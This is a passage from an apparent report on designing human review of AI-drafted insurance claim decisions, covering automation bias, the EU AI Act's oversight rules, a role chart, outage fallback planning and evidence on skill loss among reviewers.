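Airlines began to deal with similar gaps after several accidents in the 1970s. One crew ran out of fuel, and another crashed while distracted by a faulty landing-gear indicator. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, describes the training that followed. This training, called *crew resource management*, teaches crews to use all the people, information and equipment available to them. One pilot announces a change to a setting before making it, another confirms it, and both watch the result. Crews discuss likely problems before a flight, and junior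 members learn to raise concerns without being asked. The captain still makes the final decision.

For automation, Shively and colleagues add *working agreements*, which set out in advance who does what and when that changes. An autopilot might follow its route alone until it detects a hazard, then prompt the pilot. In the insurance office, an agent might pay windscreen claims of up to $500 alone and send a handler a request about anything larger. Before opening it, the handler would say or write down the payment they expect.

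The first courses borrowed heavily from business schools and assessed pilots' personalities. Pilots disliked these courses, which did not necessarily change behaviour. Airlines then had pilots practise specific behaviours in simulators and graded how well they did. In 2001 Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 accounts of such training and found that it generally changed behaviour, but they could not tell whether it made flying safer. In the flight simulator, training reduced students' commission errors but had no significant effect on their omission errors. Shively and colleagues do not report a trial of their proposal for automated teammates. An office should therefore practise these habits on planted faults and measure the result, since a seminar alone may achieve little.

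Another set of ideas comes from *high-reliability organisations*, which run dangerous operations with few accidents. Researchers first studied them on aircraft carriers, and healthcare has since adopted the idea, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These organisations assume that people will make mistakes, so they change the conditions people work in. On a carrier's flight deck, even the most junior sailor can stop a landing. Much of this research describes organisations that already had good records, so it can't show which habits made them safe or whether copying those habits would help an insurer. A stronger reason to let any reviewer call a halt is that a short, needless halt does little harm.

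### Similar weapons under different rules

Kahn and colleagues compare the US Army and Navy, which run similar automated systems in opposite ways. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles and can fire automatically unless somebody intervenes.

The Army preferred to run the Patriot missile system in automatic mode and trained its operators largely through rote drills. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, Patriot units mistook coalition aircraft for enemy targets, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system needed human approval, and a person confirmed the wrong target. The operators had the authority to refuse, but they had been trained to react quickly and trust the machine.

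The US Navy had several qualified sailors identify each contact on its Aegis combat system and taught them that parts of the system could fail. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes still shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending.

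These cases illustrate how rules and training influence reliance on a machine, but they can't show which approach is safer. The accidents happened 15 years apart in different conflicts, and the comparison doesn't include how often either system made the right decision. The cases do suggest that an office that trains its reviewers to distrust the AI should watch for reviewers rejecting sound drafts.

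Aircraft makers also disagree about who should have final authority. Airbus sets limits that pilots cannot exceed, while Boeing warns pilots but lets them go ahead. Kahn and colleagues consider both approaches successful when companies apply them consistently and explain them. Boeing did not properly tell pilots about new flight-control software on the 737 Max, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Likewise, reviewers at the insurance office need to know in advance if the software will start blocking letters they have approved.

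### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act regulates this kind of authority for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires *providers*, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), the Act appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

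The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd on camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, points out that the draft gave no reason for requiring two people here and not elsewhere. The final text requires the checks to be separate, which should keep the second checker from copying the first.

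An organisation that uses a high-risk system, the *deployer*, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch, because the explicit duty concerning automation bias falls on the provider, while the deployer controls many of its causes, including workload. A provider may also try to comply by adding a notice, but that would probably do little, since the word "Verify" beside every recommendation had no effect on the student crews.

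Enforcement will be difficult too, because one missed fault can't prove automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who might look at how quickly reviewers made their decisions. An organisation that has tested its reviewers with planted faults for a year would have much better evidence of whether its oversight works.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by safety law. For insurance, the list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health policies, so decisions on water damage and windscreens would probably fall outside Article 14.

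Data protection law may still apply to automated decisions on windscreen claims. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. In a case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it decisively, even though a person makes the final decision. An office in the EU therefore can't safely assume that it avoids this rule by having a reviewer who approves everything. If it sends out windscreen decisions that nobody has read, it may need a legal exception, such as the decision being necessary for a contract, and a way for claimants to have a person reconsider the decision.

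### Whether oversight rules do harm

Ben Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such rules can make matters worse. He examined 41 policy documents. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed human discretion and others demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that people could provide the protection these policies promised. American judges, for instance, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to more people in jail.

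Green also objects that if people can't reliably correct a bad system, requiring them to oversee it makes the system look safer than it is and gives senior officials someone to blame. In Detroit, for example, police arrested the wrong man after a false match by a face recognition system. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, although he had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies that supplied the technology more responsible than the officers, because they chose to use it. Green thinks an agency should improve or stop using a system that needs constant overrides.

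Imperfect review can still be worthwhile. The insurance office's reviewer misses 40% of faults but stops more than half of the faulty decisions from going out. Green's argument is strongest when review is used to justify adopting a system that would otherwise be too poor to use. In the office's injury claims, 20% of drafts are faulty, so a single reviewer would let through eight faulty decisions in every 100. If experienced staff made only five faulty decisions in 100 when they wrote the letters themselves, the office should improve the system or stop using it for injury claims, rather than ask reviewers to try harder.

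Laux accepts that overseers are fallible and proposes to design institutions that don't trust them too much. *First-degree* overseers take part in the original decision, as the office's reviewers do. *Second-degree* overseers check or correct it afterwards, like auditors and appeal bodies. Either may lack competence or have bad incentives, so Laux sets out six principles drawn from democratic theory:

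- justification
- limited terms of office
- collective decisions
- limited powers for each institution
- accountability and the possibility of legal challenge
- transparency

Under the first principle, an organisation would justify its use of AI and test whether the proposed oversight works. Laux takes much of this from Green, who wants government agencies to produce such evidence, so the two disagree less than they first seem to. Limited terms would stop auditors from getting too close to the companies that pay them, but new auditors may know less about the system. Collective decisions make it harder for one person with bad motives to control the outcome.

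Laux wrote mainly about public bodies, and no experiment has compared an organisation built on all six principles with an ordinary one. Still, this reply addresses the weakest point of many oversight rules, which is that nobody checks whether the overseer catches anything. Planting faults is a practical way to check this.

### A role chart for the insurance office

The chart combines the five arrangements. Two people independently review each injury draft. One person reviews each water damage draft, and a second reviews any that the filter marks as suspicious. For windscreen drafts, people see only the suspicious ones and a random sample of the rest.

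| Role | Sees | Decides | Can stop | How the office checks the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting AI | The claim file | Windscreen claims that the filter passes | Its own draft, by referring it to a person | Fault rate for each type of claim |
| Filter AI | Windscreen and water damage drafts, with their files | Which drafts get a review or a second review | A draft, until a person has looked at it | Faults in a sample of what it passed |
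| Reviewer | The file first, then the draft | Whether to approve or flag the draft | Any draft, or one type of claim | Planted faults and false alarms |
| Second reviewer | The same, without the first reviewer's decision | The same | The same | A separate score on the same measures |
| Arbiter | The file, the draft and both sets of reasons, without names | Disagreements between reviewers | Any draft | Another expert re-decides a sample |
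| Claims handler | The agent's request, the approved letter and the bank record | Payments above the agent's limit | Their own agents | Planted payments that don't match the letter |
| Auditor | A random sample from every queue, including approved drafts and agents' logs | Which faults to plant | Any type of claim | A second auditor repeats some checks |
| Incident lead | Flags, complaints and audit results | Whether to halt and when to restart | Any AI system | Time from the first warning to the halt, in drills |
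| Claims director | Monthly results for every role | Where to use AI, and the filter's threshold | Any AI system, permanently | Faults that reach claimants |

Reviewers and the auditor can halt a type of claim without permission, but only the incident lead can restart it. The lead should not have targets for the number of decisions sent out, and each shift needs a named deputy. During a halt, the office will need another way to handle urgent claims.

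The claims director answers for the decision to use AI, so that the office can't blame a reviewer for a badly chosen system. Naming who is responsible may also affect how carefully people work. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports that making people accountable for their performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. But imposed accountability had no significant effect on the airline pilots in the earlier study, so the office still has to measure catch rates.

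All the people and AI systems on the chart work from the same one-page specification. It might forbid refusing a claim without citing a policy clause, sending a letter that doesn't mention the right to appeal, or paying the same claim twice. The incident lead is responsible for this page and each week checks a few claims all the way from the first report of damage to the bank record.

A small office can give one person several roles, but it should not let auditors check their own reviews or make the person with output targets the incident lead. Before relying on the chart, the office can test it by planting the $400 payment that should have been $4,000 and seeing who catches it. Under this chart, the claims handler should catch it, because they see both the letter and the payment. But if the payment is below the agent's limit, no handler will look at it, so the office should have software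 compare every payment with its letter.

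## Keeping work going when the AI fails

Claims keep arriving at the insurance office when the incident lead halts the drafting AI or the company that runs it has an outage. People then have to decide the claims themselves, and after a year or two of checking drafts they may have become slow at it or lost the knowledge they need.

### Outages in autumn 2026

On Saturday, November 21, 2026, requests to ChatGPT, and to the service that lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models, began to fail. The outage lasted 211 minutes, and at its worst 75% of requests failed. *OpenAI's 3.5-Hour Outage Failed 75% of ChatGPT Requests* (Faisal, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that maintenance on the database behind its login system had knocked out two copies of the data at the same moment, so the second copy could not stand in for the first.

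ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of September 3. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted about half an hour, and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. Some of Grok's services were down for about three and a half hours. Its developer, SpaceXAI, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, calls it unusual for all three to go down at once. The providers have not identified a common cause.

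Xinhua doesn't cover how customers' offices coped. A Microsoft 365 outage in November gives some idea, although its email and office software is not an AI service. The outage lasted more than 12 hours, and sheriff's offices, courts, state agencies and hospitals lost email. Sellers (2026), in *Hospitals, airlines and governments hit by Microsoft outage*, suggests that the bigger risk for insurers may be what staff did to keep working. In a claims office, somebody with a long queue might paste a claimant's medical records into a personal chatbot account and send out whatever the chatbot wrote. A fallback plan should therefore list the tools staff may use, and staff should be able to read the plan when email is down.

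Most AI outages are shorter. Outage.Report's *Is Claude down?* lists 17 incidents in the 12 months to August 2026, averaging 49 minutes and totalling 14 hours. An AI system withdrawn because of a fault can be unavailable for much longer, since somebody has to find the cause and test the repair.

### What 20 people can do by hand

The office's 20 reviewers have 130 hours a day between them, and checking 1,000 drafts takes 100 of those hours. If deciding a claim by hand takes 30 minutes, five more than someone who does it regularly would need, the reviewers can decide 260 claims a day without the AI, and 740 have to wait. Once the AI is back, the 30 spare hours are enough to check 300 extra drafts a day, so the backlog from each full day without it takes about two and a half days to clear.

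The gap is wider if the office has used AI to cut staff. If people review only the suspicious windscreen drafts, about nine reviewers can handle the ordinary work, but nine people can decide only 117 claims a day by hand.

Since most claims will have to wait, the office should rank them by the cost of a day's delay, which differs from the cost of a fault. The costs in this table are invented.

| Claims | Arriving each day | Cost of a day's delay, per claim | Decided by hand | Left waiting |
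|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water damage, home uninhabitable | 60 | $200 | 60 | 0 |
| Injury, money needed for treatment | 40 | $150 | 40 | 0 |
| Other water damage | 240 | $20 | 160 | 80 |
| Other injuries | 60 | $10 | 0 | 60 |
| Windscreens | 600 | $5 | 0 | 600 |

In this order, the first day's delays cost $5,200, compared with about $19,500 if people took claims at random. The office should redo the ranking every morning, because a claimant can easily wait a day for a windscreen but not a month. It should also rank claims as they arrive, using a rule that a clerk can apply, because if the drafting AI does the ranking, the office loses the ranking as well as the drafts when the AI fails.

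Simpler rules for small claims would help more than faster work. The office could agree in advance that during an outage it will pay small windscreen invoices from approved repairers after a one-minute look at the policy. These invoices would take ten staff hours a day, leaving 120 hours for the other 400 claims, enough to decide 240 of them. The number of claims left waiting would fall from 740 to 160, although the office would pay some windscreen claims that it would normally reduce or refuse. The office would need 33 people to decide those 160 as well, so it could train a reserve of 13 from other departments. Deciding all 1,000 claims in the normal way would take 77 people, and no office will keep enough staff in reserve for that.

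### A second system that fails separately

A second AI system could draft the claims instead. Suppose 10% of its drafts are faulty, twice the usual rate. If reviewers still catch 60% of the faults, 40 faulty decisions go out each day instead of 20, but no claims are held up. For most claims, this is probably better than a long delay.

The office should give the second system about 50 claims every day, even when the first is working. Reviewers can then learn which faults the second system tends to produce, and somebody will notice if its password has expired. The filter needs a separate threshold for the second system's drafts, because a threshold that suits one AI's faults may not suit another's.

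A backup is little use if it depends on the same things as the main system. Two products built on one model may make the same mistakes, and both stop if the provider withdraws the model. Two different models from one provider may share a login system, as OpenAI's services did in November. Even rival providers may rent computers in the same building. Both systems may also need the office's own network and policy database, so a failure there stops both.

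An office gains more from a backup with separate dependencies than from one with slightly less downtime. Claude's 14 hours of downtime are about 0.16% of a year. If a second service were down equally often and for unrelated reasons, both would be down together for about 80 seconds a year. If a tenth of their downtime had a shared cause, they would be down together for about 1.4 hours, roughly 60 times as long.

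On the same assumptions, three unrelated services would all be down at the same time only once in several thousand years. This makes it hard to believe that the September 3 outages were pure coincidence, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* raises the possibility of a shared dependency that nobody has seen. But the calculation assumes that outages are equally likely at all hours, and the tracker probably misses small ones. The outages could also overlap without any shared equipment, because when one service fails, its users may rush to the others and overload them. In that case, the office's backup would be slowest just when the office needed it.

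Providers may not know or disclose everything they depend on. The office can at least test its own side by blocking every connection to the first provider on a quiet afternoon and checking whether the second system still produces drafts.

### When to switch

The office shouldn't switch to working by hand at the first error message, because most outages end within about an hour. It can hold 200 unreviewed drafts in reserve, enough to keep 20 reviewers busy for an hour.

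Suppose that switching to manual work and back takes each person 30 minutes. A sensible rule is to switch once people have lost that much time after the stock runs out, which here is 90 minutes after the outage began. However long the outage lasts, people lose at most twice as much time under this rule as they would if they had known its length in advance. The office would have waited through an average Claude incident without switching, and worked by hand for the last two hours of the OpenAI outage in November.

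There are two exceptions to the rule. A few reviewers should start on the urgent claims immediately, because a family without a habitable home shouldn't have to wait. And if the incident lead has halted the AI because of a fault, everyone should switch at once, since the drafts in stock may contain the same fault.

### Returning to manual work in the laboratory

These plans assume that the reviewers can still decide a claim. Psychologists call people's performance after automation stops *return-to-manual performance*. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, most of them with students, found that with more automation, people performed better while it worked but worse when they suddenly had to take over. The average correlation between the amount of automation and performance, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 after a breakdown.

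The trade-off looked steepest where automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. For experiments that crossed this line, the correlations were 0.68 and −0.90. An AI crosses it when it drafts a whole claim decision instead of only finding the relevant policy clauses. But only two of these experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, both from the same research group. The analysis also used only the ranking of conditions, not the size of the differences between them, so −0.90 doesn't mean that performance fell sharply.

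One of the two was an experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. It found that the harm was small. They trained 56 engineering students to find and manage faults in a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. Everybody first worked by hand for 40 minutes. For the next two hours, one group continued by hand and three groups had an automated aid. The simplest aid gave a diagnosis, the second also listed what to do, and the third carried out the repair once the student agreed. Then everyone worked by hand again.

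The students who had used an aid diagnosed as many faults correctly as before, and did so faster, probably because of practice. The only sign of harm was in how well they kept the oxygen at the right level during a fault. Students who had used the first two aids improved at this, but those whose aid had done everything became slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues describe this evidence as weak, but it suggests that people are most likely to lose skill at the parts of a job they no longer do at all. Claims reviewers who still read the file may keep their judgement about coverage but get slower at calculating a payout or writing a refusal.

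### Skill loss among doctors

Two hours with an aid is too short a time to show how a skill changes over months. The best-known evidence on such changes comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021. From then on, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

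The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before they started using the AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients even with the AI on, so the AI may have been making up for a decline that it had helped to cause.

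A before-and-after comparison can't establish that, because other things changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that doctors may have found less because they were busier and more tired. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues add that detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which would also happen if those high rates had been partly luck. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before.

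A larger Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers counted the patients found to have at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
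|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did no better or worse than before they had AI. The trial provides stronger evidence against a large loss than against a small one. The results for the experienced doctors are consistent with a fall to about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

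Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. This would be only partly reassuring for an office, because an outage begins while people are still used to working with the AI.

### Learning while the AI does the work

There is more evidence about people who are still learning. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students who wrote code with AI scored 89% on the task, compared with 69% for 26 students who worked without it. Two days later, the AI group scored 39% on a test of what they remembered, compared with 52% for the other group, and 12 of the students who had used AI could not recall a single line of their code. But the students without AI spent nearly twice as long on at least one of the tasks, which may explain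 part of the difference in recall.

Professionals can also learn less when they work with AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers had to learn an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster.

Other experiments found no such harm. In one by Contractor and Reyes, which the same overview describes, 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Those who had used an assistant earlier scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business task. When the researchers took the AI away, people who had used it did no worse than the others, and those with less education did modestly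 better. The follow-up came soon after the task, so it can't show whether the benefit lasted.

How people use the AI seems to explain some of the disagreement. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, people who asked the assistant to explain ideas kept their gains, but those who had it write text for them did not. In a set of trials with 1,222 people, AI harmed later unaided work mainly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. But people chose what to ask for, and those already struggling may be more likely to ask for the answer. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar split in records of 10,419 users of a programming contest site. Users whose practice looked more AI-assisted generally improved more slowly, but this was not true of those linked to elite competition teams.

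*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI help immediately made people more accurate at checking, but their accuracy on new items just after using it fell over several weeks. If the same happens in an office, reviewers could be catching fewer faults long before an outage reveals the problem.

None of these studies followed experienced office workers through a year of reviewing drafts. On present evidence, an office has more reason to worry about juniors, who may never learn to decide a claim, than about experienced staff who learned before the office used AI. Bainbridge had the same worry about later generations of plant operators.

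### Keeping people in practice

Regular work without AI is the most obvious remedy, but the Polish doctors did 47% of their later procedures that way and their detection rate still fell. If the AI caused the fall, working without it about half the time was not enough to prevent it. The study had no group that used AI every day, so we don't know whether working without it made the loss smaller.

Regular manual work is still worth trying in the insurance office because it also shows how common faults are in manual decisions, which the office needs to know before it can say whether the AI is an improvement. If each reviewer decides six claims a week by hand, the team spends 48 more hours than it would checking drafts, about a third of its spare time. The AI can draft decisions on the same claims without showing them to anyone, and software can compare the results. Each disagreement points to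 a fault by either the person or the AI.

The office could test both its staff and its outage plan by switching off the AI without warning for half a day each quarter. Reviewers would decide about 130 claims by hand, and the other 370 would take a little over a day to clear. The drill would show whether 30 minutes per claim is realistic. If the true figure is 45 minutes, the office can decide only 173 claims a day during an outage, and the reserve of 13 people is too small.

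Results from normal days can't replace a drill. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* that people's scores on logic puzzles with AI overestimated how well they did once it was gone. In one of the experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had solved fraction problems with AI solved fewer once they lost it. People may also give up sooner. Those in the experiment seemed to skip more problems after losing AI, although that difference was not statistically significant overall.

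Airlines have long rehearsed failures in simulators, but there seems to be no controlled trial of AI-outage drills in offices, or of rotation, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend for people who supervise agents. The office could use rotation to keep its reserve ready. If the 13 people from other departments spent a day a month deciding claims by hand, they would decide about 170 claims between them and learn of any changes to the policies.

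Having juniors produce work as well as check it is the measure with the best evidence from outside aviation, although that evidence comes from a school. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a trial in high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI help improved students' practice but lowered their scores when they later worked without it. A version designed to guide students largely avoided this harm. The office could apply this by having juniors write a complete decision before they see the AI's draft, then ask the AI to explain any difference. Writing a decision takes about 24 minutes longer than reviewing one, so a junior who writes two a day spends an extra 48 minutes. An experienced colleague should mark some of these decisions, because a junior who can't yet decide an injury claim by hand isn't ready to approve an AI's decision on one.
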